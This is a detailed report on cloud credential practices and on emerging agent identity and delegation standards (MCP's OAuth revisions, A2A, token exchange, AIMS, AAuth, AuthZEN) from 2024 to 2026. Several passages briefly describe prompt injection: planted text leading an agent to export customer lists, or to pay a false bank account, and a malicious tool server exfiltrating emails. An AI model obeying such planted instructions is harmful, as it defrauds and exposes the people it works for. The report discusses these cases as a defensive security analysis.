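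Government requirements can reach old systems as well as new ones, as the 2015 campaign did, but they apply only to certain organizations. Insurers deal with a wider range of firms but know less about each. Many began asking about multi-factor login around 2021, after heavy losses to ransomware. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered an attack, alleging that the firm had overstated its use of multi-factor login on its application. The two sides soon agreed to void the policy. The case gave other firms a reason to answer accurately, but an insurer that relies on a form may discover an inaccurate answer only after a claim.

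### Do incidents create designs?

Almost any control has a precursor, so the claim that incidents merely speed up existing designs is easy to overstate. A stricter test is whether someone had already described the particular mechanism in enough detail for others to use it. Multi-factor login at Snowflake passes easily, since it was already in the product. Zero trust also passes, because NIST's guide was complete, although each agency still had to work out its own system.

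Amazon's credential service is a mixed case, because Amazon took the goal from its competitors but designed its own mechanism. Google and Microsoft had shown that a provider could block such requests by requiring a fixed label on every request, and their experience gave evidence that customers could accept such a check. Amazon instead required a session token, which the company argued was always more effective than a label alone.

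Sometimes an incident does produce a new mechanism. In 2009, the OAuth group added a verification code in direct response to a newly found flaw. Google's redesign after the 2009 intrusion is a larger example, though others had already argued against trusting office networks. A group can repair one protocol quickly because few people have to agree on the change. A government that must instruct hundreds of agencies within months has much more reason to choose something already written.

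### A breach that changed little

A finished design and a serious breach are sometimes not enough to get a security control adopted. Amazon began offering temporary credentials for programs on its servers in 2012, but the ride-hailing company Uber was still using Amazon access keys that work until someone disables them. An intruder used an exposed Uber key in 2014. In 2016, attackers found another in one of Uber's private code repositories and used it to download data on 57 million riders and drivers.

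Uber settled with the US states over the breach for $148 million in 2018, but long-lived keys remained common. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that among Amazon users with active keys, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Some of that increase may reflect progress, because the remaining keys get older on average as firms stop creating new ones. Among organizations that deploy software to Amazon through GitHub Actions, the share using only temporary credentials rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026. Still, 43% of Amazon users had active keys created within the past year.

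Several things weakened the effect of the Uber breach. Much of the public anger concerned Uber's decision to pay the attackers and keep quiet for a year, which other companies could condemn without checking their own keys. Amazon still let customers create long-lived keys, and programs running outside its cloud often depended on them. Replacing an old key also means finding every program that uses it, and missing one may interrupt the firm's business. Leaving the key in place usually causes no noticeable problem.

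Providers have since made the same choice for AI services. Microsoft's Azure creates long-lived keys by default for its AI model service, and Datadog found that 97% of organizations left that setting unchanged. Amazon customers have to create such keys themselves, and 17% of organizations using the equivalent service had one in use. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an Azure key may exist without anyone using it, but a thief could use either kind. According to NIST, developers often give AI agents long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get the agents working.

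## The first agent protocols, November 2024 to December 2025

A language model by itself only produces text. If it gives a wrong answer about an unpaid invoice, nothing happens until someone acts on it. Tool calling lets a program act on the model's output. A developer describes functions to the model, such as searching a database or sending a payment. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to use, and the surrounding program runs it. OpenAI offered tool calling to developers in June 2023, and its competitors soon did too.

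The scheduling app in the earlier OAuth example makes only the requests its developer wrote in advance. An agent chooses its requests while it works, partly based on text it has just read, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text. This makes its requests much harder to predict, so its permissions have to be safe for anything the model might try.

The first problem developers noticed was that every new data source needed its own custom connection, as Anthropic described in its launch post, *Model Context Protocol*. Ten AI applications and 50 services could need 500 connectors. If all 60 follow one protocol, each needs to support it only once. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose on November 25, 2024. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had created it.

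### One tool call

The Model Context Protocol documentation describes three participants. The host is the AI application a person uses. The server is a program that offers tools, either on the same computer or over the internet. The client is a component of the host that manages the connection to one server.

Suppose the firm's accounting system has an MCP server, and Dana asks her AI assistant which invoices are due this week:

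1. Connection: the assistant creates a client for the accounting server, and the two agree on a protocol version and on the features they both support.
2. Discovery: the client asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it accepts.
3. Choice: the assistant passes the list to the model along with Dana's question. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
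4. Call: the client sends the request to the server.
5. Result: the server runs the search and returns the invoices. The assistant adds them to the conversation, and the model writes an answer.

The request in the fourth step might be:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_invoices",
    "arguments": {
      "status": "unpaid",
      "due_before": "2025-12-12"
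    }
  }
}
```

Nothing in this message identifies Dana or her assistant. On a remote connection that uses OAuth, the token travels separately, in the header of the web request. MCP's maintainers could therefore rewrite the authorization rules several times without changing how tools worked.

### No rules, then OAuth

The launch version of the Model Context Protocol left authentication and authorization out of its core specification, so clients and servers had to arrange their own (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). This mattered little at first, because the first working servers were processes that the Claude Desktop app ran on the user's own computer (Willison, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). A local server could read a key from the computer's settings. But a company that wanted to offer its service to strangers over the internet had no standard way to identify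 who was connecting.

The March 26, 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added OAuth for remote servers. A client needed only the server's address, where it looked for a file listing the login and token pages. If it found none, it tried three standard addresses. The new rules also recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an app register with a provider automatically. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an app with each provider beforehand, but MCP users can connect any client to any server, even if the developers of the two have never heard of each other.

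Authorization was optional in the March 2025 revision and in both later revisions that year. Under the rules, local servers were also supposed to keep taking credentials from their environment rather than use the OAuth procedure.

### Parecki's objection

Eight days later, Parecki (2025) argued in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that the design combined two jobs that OAuth keeps separate, issuing tokens and checking them. Aaron Parecki edits OAuth specifications at the IETF and works for Okta, which sells login systems to companies. The March text allowed a separate service to issue tokens, but clients looked for the login details at the MCP server's own address, so the server in effect had to do both jobs. Developers had complained that doing both was too much work.

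Parecki thought very little needed to change. A specification called Protected Resource Metadata already let a server publish a short file naming the authorization server it trusts. An MCP authorization server did not have to do much either. PayPal's sent users straight to the company's existing login page, so PayPal did not need a second system of user accounts.

Some developers wanted MCP servers to accept tokens directly from a company's own login provider. Parecki opposed this because it confused the roles in a different way. He thought a token for an MCP server should work only on that server, and not even on the same company's ordinary API.

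The revision of June 18 adopted his proposal. According to Parecki (2025), the main change was that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in. The revision also limited where a token could work. Suppose Dana connects her assistant to the accounting server and to a free currency converter that turns out to be malicious. If both accept tokens from the same issuer, the converter could present the token it receives to the accounting server. Under the June rules, the client has to name the intended server when it requests a token, and every server has to reject tokens meant for another. A server that calls another service also has to get its own token for that service and may not pass on the client's.

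The naming rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). The protection is incomplete if the authorization server ignores the name. The rules required clients to send the name even to authorization servers that ignored it, so that the check would start working once those servers began using it.

### Who is the client?

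In August 2025 a post on the official Model Context Protocol blog listed problems with automatic registration. Every installation created a new record, so an administrator might find thousands of entries for one application. The provider had no safe way to tell a client that its registration had expired. Anyone could write to the provider's database without logging in. A malicious program could also register as "Claude Desktop", and the consent page would then show Dana a name she trusted.

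Security in practice was worse than the list suggests. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues tested remote MCP servers that used authorization and found a flaw in the registration process at 96.6% of them. Some of the flaws let attackers intercept the codes that clients exchange for tokens.

The revision of November 25, 2025 changed the preferred registration method for clients and servers with no earlier relationship. A client's identifier is now a web address that its developer controls. The authorization server fetches a document from that address, which gives the client's name and the addresses to which the server may send users back. *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) describes this as trust based on domain names, so anyone who trusts example.com can trust a client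 whose identifier is an address on that domain. IETF's *Client ID Metadata Document* slides add that a company can choose to accept only client addresses it has already approved.

The method works less well for desktop applications, because a malicious program on Dana's computer can present a legitimate application's address as its own. It also makes authorization servers fetch data from addresses that strangers supply. According to the November Model Context Protocol rules, an attacker could use this for server-side request forgery, the technique behind the Capital One theft. Automatic registration remained in the specification as a fallback for older software, so providers that left it on still had its flaws.

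The same revision let an agent start with few permissions and ask for more. If Dana's assistant has a token for reading invoices and tries to pay one, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The assistant can then ask her to approve it. But when a server gives no guidance, the client requests every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client can't determine which ones a task will need.

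| Version | Authorization | Main problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core specification | (launch) |
| March 2025 | OAuth for remote servers, with automatic registration | No common way to log in to a remote server |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization server; tokens limited to one server | Servers had to issue tokens, and a malicious server could reuse one |
| November 2025 | Web addresses as client identifiers; permissions added as needed; optional company-wide control | Registration was unreliable, and clients asked for too much at once |

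None of these rules can stop an approved server from misusing its access. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that worked normally for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. A perfect OAuth login would not have prevented this, because users had chosen to give the server access to their email.

### Agent2Agent and the Linux Foundation

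In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing work from one agent to another. If the firm's invoice agent finds a charge it cannot explain, it might ask the supplier's agent for the delivery record. With A2A, the supplier's agent publishes a description of what it can do and how to reach it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an agent can also send progress updates during a long task. Google presented A2A as a complement to MCP, which connects agents to other kinds of software.

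A2A added little on permissions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that A2A lets agents discover one another and sign their descriptions but leaves identity and authorization to other protocols.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, on June 23, 2025. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists the founding companies as Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that the number of supporting organizations grew from about 50 to more than 150 within a year, although supporting a protocol can mean much less than running it.

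MCP followed on December 9, when the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. The eight platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Willison (2025) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation* that platinum membership cost $350,000.

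Money buys more influence at the Agentic AI Foundation than at comparable foundations. Bucknall and colleagues found that each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee, and that the charter limits platinum membership to eight. All gold members together share one board seat. Silver members have no board seats, whereas silver members of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which manages Kubernetes, elect up to three board members. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

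MCP's maintainers still make its technical decisions. Two lead maintainers have the final say and hold their positions for life, and only they can propose changes to the project's governance. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of randomly chosen participants appoints the leaders, and participants can start a process to remove them. Bucknall and colleagues do not allege abuse, and they acknowledge that a small group might fix security problems faster. The IETF is also less open in practice than its rules suggest, since the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its drafts in the 2010s.

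### How MCP moved so fast

At the end of 2025 MCP was a de facto standard, not a formal one. It had four versions and had joined the Agentic AI Foundation in just over a year, but the foundation's board oversees budgets and new projects and does not vote on MCP's text. The OAuth group also had a stable first version within a year, before any standards body was involved. MCP's first year is therefore not directly comparable to the time formal standards took. The role-based standard spent 28 months in committee between 2001 and 2004, and OAuth 2.0 came almost six years after the first OAuth discussions.

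Much of MCP's speed also came from work that others had spent years on. Engineers began Protected Resource Metadata in 2016, the OAuth working group adopted it in 2023, and the IETF published it on April 23, 2025. MCP required it eight weeks later. In November, MCP recommended a document that the OAuth group had adopted as a draft only the month before. Using others' work saved the maintainers years, but they accepted the risk that the draft would change.

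OpenAI's decision to support MCP across its products, beginning in March 2025, probably mattered more than any committee. A rival's protocol had become the easiest way to reach tools, and service providers could now build one server for both companies' users. By December 2025, according to the MCP Protocol Blog, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all worked as clients, the software kits were downloaded 97 million times a month, and 10,000 servers were active. Downloads greatly overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same software repeatedly. The list of clients is better evidence of adoption, and it meets the definition of consolidation for tool connections.

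The security rules spread more slowly than the protocol. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) noted in January that more software implemented the June version than the November one. Authorization was optional for servers under both versions.

### Research proposals for identifying agents

Some researchers were working on agent identity before MCP existed. *IDs for AI Systems*, a June 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed identifiers for individual running instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up safety certifications or find out whom to contact if the system malfunctioned. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most worthwhile for systems that could do a lot, such as make payments or contact people.

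Chan and a partly different group widened the idea in January 2025 in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They argued that agents need shared systems outside the model, much as online shopping needed encrypted connections. These systems would attribute actions to particular agents and users, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm. One proposal was rollbacks, which would undo an agent's action in a similar way to a bank reversing a mistaken payment.

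The same month, Tobin South, Chan and others described a more specific design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent and describes its properties, and the third records that the user has authorized the agent within stated limits. A payment service could then tell that a request came from Dana's agent rather than from Dana, and check whether she had allowed it. The paper also suggested translating instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules that people could review. If Dana wrote "pay routine invoices under €500", someone would still have to decide which invoices count as routine.

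MCP took up the part of this agenda that OAuth already covered. Its November identifier names an application, not an instance, and the maintainers saw this as an advantage because it kept records tidy. If Dana runs two agents in the same application, one to read contracts and one to pay suppliers, both have the same client identifier. Their tokens may carry different scopes, but a log that records only the user and the client cannot show which agent acted. The instance-level identifiers that Chan and colleagues wanted would solve this, but would require issuing and withdrawing many more identities.

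In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The paper argued that existing standards were good enough when an agent worked inside one organization with a user present, but inadequate when agents worked unattended for long periods, crossed between organizations or passed tasks to other agents. It called for agents to act openly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user, and warned that separate proprietary systems would divide the market.

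Otsuka and colleagues accepted that diagnosis but doubted the part of the remedy that sends approval requests to the user on another device. An agent that processes 300 invoices an hour and needs approval for each one would interrupt Dana five times a minute, and she would soon approve every request without reading it. Limiting approvals to large or unusual payments is more practical, but then a written rule has to identify the dangerous ones.

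### The first products

Microsoft, Amazon and Okta announced identity products for agents between May and July 2025, before the OpenID Foundation's paper. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gave agents built with Microsoft tools an entry in Entra, the directory many companies already used for their employees, so administrators could see agents and staff in one place. Amazon previewed AgentCore Identity in July and made it generally available in October. It issues workload identities to agents, stores the tokens they use to reach outside services, and accepts logins from other companies' directories.

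Okta's Cross App Access addressed a gap in what employers could see. When Dana connected an AI assistant to a project-management service, the two exchanged tokens directly, and her firm's login system recorded only that she had logged in to the service. Parecki explains how Cross App Access changes this:

1. Dana logs in to the assistant through her firm's login provider.
2. The assistant asks that provider for permission to reach the project-management service.
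3. The provider checks the firm's policy and, if the policy allows the connection, issues a temporary token.
4. The assistant exchanges the temporary token for an access token at the service's authorization server.

The firm can now end the connection in one place. Dana no longer sees a consent page, so her employer now makes the decision about her work data. Auth0, which Okta owns, presents this change as a benefit in its *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026).

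All three companies mostly extended what they already sold. Microsoft added a new kind of entry to its directory, and Okta added a new exchange to its login service. Amazon came closest to building a separate product, but it still relied on OAuth and the idea of workload identity. Okta gained the most from the standards process in 2025. It announced Cross App Access in June, and by November the method was an official MCP extension under the neutral name "Enterprise-Managed Authorization". Competing login providers can implement it too, but Okta benefits because the method puts the login provider in the middle of every connection, and Okta sells login services.

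Specialists disagree about whether extending OAuth will be enough. In an April 2026 talk titled "Evolution, not Revolution", Parecki (2026, *MCP Dev Summit*) defended extension on the grounds that agents do not remove the relationships between parties that OAuth protects. Otsuka and colleagues think systems designed for people can't be adapted to agents and that agent identity needs a new design. Their own ratings partly support both views, since they found that OAuth handles delegation from a user to one agent well but has no way to follow authority through a chain of several agents. Most products of 2025 needed only delegation to one agent.

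Many organizations had not reached even that point. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

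## Agent identity and delegation standards in 2026

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which may hand part of that to a third. No finished standard fully controls what happens to the permission a person gave the first agent as the work is passed along. By December 2026, NIST, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation were working on this problem, mostly in drafts.

### NIST asks for advice

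On February 5, 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstration systems from commercial products, proposed a project on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asked for comments by April 2. It limited the project to agents that a company runs on systems it controls, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The center was considering MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, along with a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems and another for attribute-based access control. The project's main product would be a voluntary practice guide.

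Some of their questions had no ready answer, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. They also asked about responses that combine several sources. For example, Dana may be allowed to see a department's total salary bill and its staff list, but if the department has only one employee, an agent that combines the two reveals that person's salary to her.

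On February 17 NIST announced a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. In March a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) replied to NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. In a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. The session's description still listed the demonstration project as "planned".

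NIST published some of what it had learned on August 27. Many people give an agent their own password, or run it on their own computer under their own account. Either way, the agent can do everything they can, and no one can tell from the records which actions were the agent's. NIST thought companies could already fix much of this with OAuth and SPIFFE. Consumer services have a harder task, because a shop has no control over the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, was looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work was at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, sets out principles for the systems that issue and manage agents' identities.

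### Dana, A, B and C

Suppose Dana asks agent A to deal with this week's invoices. A can read invoices, read orders and make payments. It asks agent B to check one invoice against the order, and B asks agent C to fetch the order from the firm's order system.

If every agent reuses Dana's token, the order system records only Dana. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes what happens when text planted on a web page leads an agent to export a customer list at 2 a.m. In the logs, this looks like an employee running a legitimate export.

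OAuth token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. Before A calls B, it sends the authorization server its current token and proof of its own identity, and names B as the recipient. The server can then issue a token with Dana in a field called "sub", for subject, and A in a field called "act", for actor. B and C do the same in turn:

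| Call | Recipient | Person ("sub") | Agents on record ("act") | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Agent B | Dana | A | Read invoices, read orders |
| B to C | Agent C | Dana | B, and before it A | Read orders |
| C to the order system | Order system | Dana | C, and before it B and A | Read orders |

Leaving out the expiry time and some other fields, the token that reaches the order system contains:

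```json
{
  "aud": "https://orders.firm.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-c",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-b",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
    }
  }
}
```

The current agent is on the outside and the earliest is in the middle. An investigator can read the whole route from one token.

The permissions in the table shrink or stay the same at each step. If D is the set of things Dana may do, and A, B and C also stand for what each agent may do on her behalf, the rule is:

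D ⊇ A ⊇ B ⊇ C

Each agent should receive only the permissions its part of the task requires, and its token should expire no later than the previous agent's token. Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the order's delivery notes to pay a different bank account. C may read the instruction and try to follow it, but C's token does not cover payments. The limits on C's token do not apply to A, however, so if C copies the false account number into its answer and B passes it on, A still has permission to pay.

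### What token exchange leaves open

RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide which permissions go into the new token, so it does not enforce the shrinking rule. If B requests permission to make payments, a server that checks only whether Dana may make payments could grant it, and B would then have more permissions than A gave it.

Under the specification, the order system should base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current agent, C. Earlier agents are listed only for information, so the order system is not supposed to refuse the request because B appears in the middle of the chain, even if the firm has banned B.

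The specification does not guarantee that the chain is complete, either. The "act" field is optional, and the authorization server fills it in. The agents do not sign their own entries, so the order system has to trust that the server included them all. Exchanging a token also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Dana withdraws A's access at noon, C's token may keep working until it expires. A separate system has to communicate the withdrawal.

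All this assumes each agent has its own identity. At a meeting in Vienna in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described agents that share their credentials with the helpers they start, so every request appears to come from the first agent. His draft, PEDIGREE, would record each handover separately. According to the IETF's notes, one participant asked how agents could share a credential tied to a private key. Aaron Parecki, who had proposed the 2025 fix to MCP's login rules, thought existing OAuth techniques could prevent the sharing.

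*DAAP* (Kumar, 2026), an August draft, is narrower. It builds on token exchange, adds rules for reducing permissions at each handover, and uses tokens that work only for the program holding a particular key. It leaves budgets, payments and the storage of audit records to other specifications.

Even the rule itself is uncertain between companies. If C belongs to a supplier, it may be able to read delivery records that Dana has never had access to, in which case its permissions are not a subset of hers. The supplier may also name its scopes differently, and Dana's authorization server cannot then compare the two lists. George Fletcher, who has been reviewing delegation proposals for the OAuth group, reminded the Vienna meeting that permissions do not always shrink when delegation crosses from one company to another.

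Transaction tokens address a smaller part of the problem, inside a single service. A payment service may consist of several programs that pass each request along. If they also pass along A's access token, someone who finds it in a log can use it to start a different payment. The service can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token tied to this payment and its amount, so a thief cannot change €480 to €4,800 or use the token for anything else. The design covers programs within one organization's trust boundary, though some participants in Vienna mentioned proposals to extend it across boundaries.

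### AIMS and the case for reuse

The status of these documents is easy to misread because the IETF hosts all of them on the same site. Anyone can post an individual draft, which expires after six months unless its author replaces it. A working group can adopt a draft as the starting point for its own work, and the group's name then replaces the author's in the file name. Adoption does not mean the group agrees with the text. The specification is finished only when the IETF publishes it as an RFC, and some RFCs only give information or advice.

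The proposal with the broadest industry support is the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The six work for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. AIMS is a guide to combining existing specifications and defines no new protocol. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo recalls an IETF meeting in Montreal where every working group seemed to view agents from its own perspective.

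AIMS treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it finishes. From this follow several rules in the July 2026 draft:

- Identity: each agent has exactly one identifier in the format of the IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identities for programs. A SPIFFE name qualifies.
- Credentials: the agent has a credential tied to a cryptographic key, which should be short-lived. The draft calls fixed API keys an "antipattern".
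- Separation: the language model must not have access to any credentials. The program around the model holds them, so planted instructions cannot lead the model to reveal them.
- Delegation: the access token names the agent as the client and Dana as the subject, and services must consider both.
- Approval: a click in the agent's own window authorizes nothing by itself. The authorization server has to issue the permission.

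For work across companies, AIMS refers to several drafts on exchanging a token from one authorization server for a token from another. Okta sells a method based on one of these drafts as Cross App Access.

The draft does not standardize the policy that determines what an agent may do, because that depends on the organization. It also assumes that someone or something has already turned the task, such as "Deal with this week's invoices", into a list of permissions. A mistake at that step would be the most likely to give A too many permissions.

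The WIMSE group discussed the proposal on June 3. Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). He wanted it to explain where the WIMSE parts were enough and where a company also needed OAuth. Paul Carleton, speaking from experience with MCP, said every conversation with large companies turned to how agents should authenticate, and the draft offered common ground. He asked for specific examples of delegation.

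In Vienna the next month, several people supported adopting the draft, including Nick Steele of OpenAI, who co-wrote it. One participant opposed adopting it yet because it mixed up definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret would count as one. This second objection matters in practice because an agent on Dana's laptop that runs under her account may have no identity of its own for a server to check.

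According to the IETF's page for the July text by Kasselman and colleagues, WIMSE had adopted it by September 9 under the name draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Pieter Kasselman co-chairs the group with Justin Richer, who led the adoption discussion. AIMS depends on other WIMSE drafts that were unfinished in July. The credentials draft was in its last call for comments within the group, and the drafts on identifiers and overall architecture were waiting for theirs.

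### Two drafts called AAuth

Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. The IETF (2025) lists the earlier one as "AI Authorization (aauth)" among the OAuth group's slides for July 2025. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White designed it as an extension of OAuth for agents that talk to people by telephone or text message, where there is no browser to show a consent page. The agent collects identifying details in conversation and uses them to request a token. The design has to guard against a model inventing or confusing those details, which could give the agent access to the wrong person's account.

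Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0 and is a co-author of OAuth 2.1, wrote the later AAuth as a separate protocol. The fifth revision, Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, dates from June 15. Agents sign their requests, much as apps did in OAuth 1.0, so a stolen token is of little use without the key. The protocol has four ways to reach a service:

- Identity-based: the service decides from the agent's verified identity.
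- Two-party: the service handles authorization itself.
- Three-party: a server acting for the person also vouches for the request.
- Four-party: the person's server deals with a separate server that controls access to the service.

A small service could begin with the simplest arrangement, while a bank might require the fourth. Hardt told the OAuth group on June 1 that AAuth had three deployments, with four more on the way. He did not think OAuth had the right foundation for agents, but advised anyone whose needs OAuth met to keep using it. The group's chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, was willing to discuss AAuth in the OAuth group and decide later whether it needed its own group.

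### OAuth 2.1 and AuthZEN

OAuth 2.1 mainly combines OAuth 2.0 with security rules that the IETF added later and removes options that proved unsafe. It contains no new method for chains of agents. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* includes revision 15, from early 2026, and the group was still debating details in March. According to the IETF (2026), John Bradley wanted to drop a weak option called "plain" from the step where an app proves that it started the login, and others agreed. Kaixuan Luo argued that the planned defense against attacks that confuse two login providers was insufficient.

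MCP's authorization rules follow the OAuth 2.1 draft, as Booth and colleagues noted in February, so the most widely used agent protocol depends on a text that the IETF could still change. The risk is modest, since most of OAuth 2.1 repeats rules that are already final. MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, and its documentation warns against using this feature to collect passwords or other sensitive data.

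AuthZEN revives part of what XACML attempted. It is a standard way for an application to ask a separate service whether to allow something, and the OpenID Foundation approved version 1.0 in early 2026. Before A pays an invoice, the accounting program might send:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": { "name": "pay" },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "4471" },
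  "context": { "agent": "agent-a" }
}
```

The answer can be as short as a "decision" field set to true or false. One message can contain many questions, which would help the accounting page that needs 100 decisions for 100 invoices. AuthZEN standardizes only the question and the answer, so the firm can write its rules in Cedar, Rego or anything else. But software vendors still have to add the calls to their products, an obstacle XACML never overcame.

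| Work | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Trades one token for another and can name both person and agent | RFC, January 2020 |
| AuthZEN 1.0 | Asks a decision service for a yes or no | Final OpenID specification, early 2026 |
| OAuth 2.1 | Combines OAuth 2.0 with later security rules | Adopted draft, revision 15 in early 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Ties a token to one transaction inside a service | Adopted draft |
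| AIMS | Shows how to combine existing specifications for agents | Adopted draft by September 2026 |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Replaces OAuth for agents, with signed requests | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Gets tokens for agents reached by phone or text | Individual draft, July 2025 |
| DAAP | Adds rules for shrinking permissions | Individual draft, August 2026 |
| PEDIGREE | Records each handover between agents | Individual draft, July 2026 |

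### Thirty-two drafts in six months

Several people tried to work out what these proposals covered. In March, about 100 people, 60 of them online, attended a side meeting on agent security. One of the five presentations compared current security standards with what agents need. The IETF's summary lists authentication between agents in different organizations as a main topic.

Fletcher's review for the OAuth group was broader. He asked the AI model Claude to find IETF drafts on agents and delegation, added links from mailing lists and elsewhere, and had Claude evaluate the drafts. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), he counted 32 drafts in the previous six months and sorted them into delegation (seven drafts), agent identity, discovery, audit and related work. All 32 cited existing standards and working-group drafts, so most of the disagreement was about what to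 add to them.

Fletcher said even the 32 drafts were more than he could process, so nobody had checked every classification by hand. His count also gives an abandoned draft the same weight as one that companies are using, and he wondered how many of the drafts were AI-generated. But participants who knew the field well accepted his general picture. Several drafts used the same abbreviation, AIP, for different designs. Bjorn Hjelm saw many solutions but no agreement on the problem, and other working groups were having the same conversation. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a Huawei draft separate from AIMS, had already proposed applying WIMSE to agents in February.

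The ratings by Otsuka and colleagues, which show a gap for chains of agents, support the same conclusion. Login and single-step delegation were close to consolidation in 2026 because nearly everyone started from OAuth, but multi-step delegation was not.

The OAuth group responded by giving its existing documents priority. Shekh-Yusef also wanted to see a proposal discussed on the mailing list, and people willing to deploy it, before it took up meeting time. The MCP project, which was receiving a similarly large number of suggestions, published a list of priorities and required a maintainer to sponsor each suggestion.

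### Whether agents need something new

Kasselman argued for existing standards on June 3, saying that AI is software and so nobody is starting from scratch. NIST took much the same position in August, describing most of the problems as ones that identity specialists had worked on for decades. The record of the past year supports them for an agent inside one company. Without waiting for another standard, such a company can already give agent A its own identity, issue it a short-lived token for a single service, and keep Dana's name on record. Many companies don't do this, which is a problem of adoption rather than of missing standards.

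Hardt's case is stronger when agents cross between companies or form long chains. Fletcher, who was not proposing to replace OAuth, also told the group that it needed something more capable than the "sub" and "act" fields. WorkOS, which sells login software, warns customers who depend on deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer". An extension could still fill the gap, as the 2009 verification code did for OAuth 1.0. Three deployments are too few to show that a separate protocol would do better.

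Neither side's designs determine whether an action is what the person wanted. One reader of NIST's August post commented that an agent can drift from its original purpose even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid. If Dana allows A to pay invoices and A pays a forged one, every token in the chain may still be correct.

People also disagree about what an identity should refer to. At a joint meeting in San Francisco in November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed whether a client identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, argues that the answer depends on the purpose. Working out who is liable for a bad purchase may require the whole delegation chain, while a service deciding whether to allow a request may need only proof of authority, without the name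 of the person who gave it.

Her larger concern is privacy. An agent's flight request can reveal that someone has a medical condition and a job interview their employer does not know about. Services that see the same identifiers can combine such details. In the invoice example, a supplier that received C's full token would learn Dana's name and how her firm divides work among its agents. AIMS advises companies to disclose only what the receiving service needs, which conflicts with putting the complete chain in every token. A firm could keep the chain in its own records and send the supplier a reference number, but the supplier would then have to trust the firm's account of who did what.

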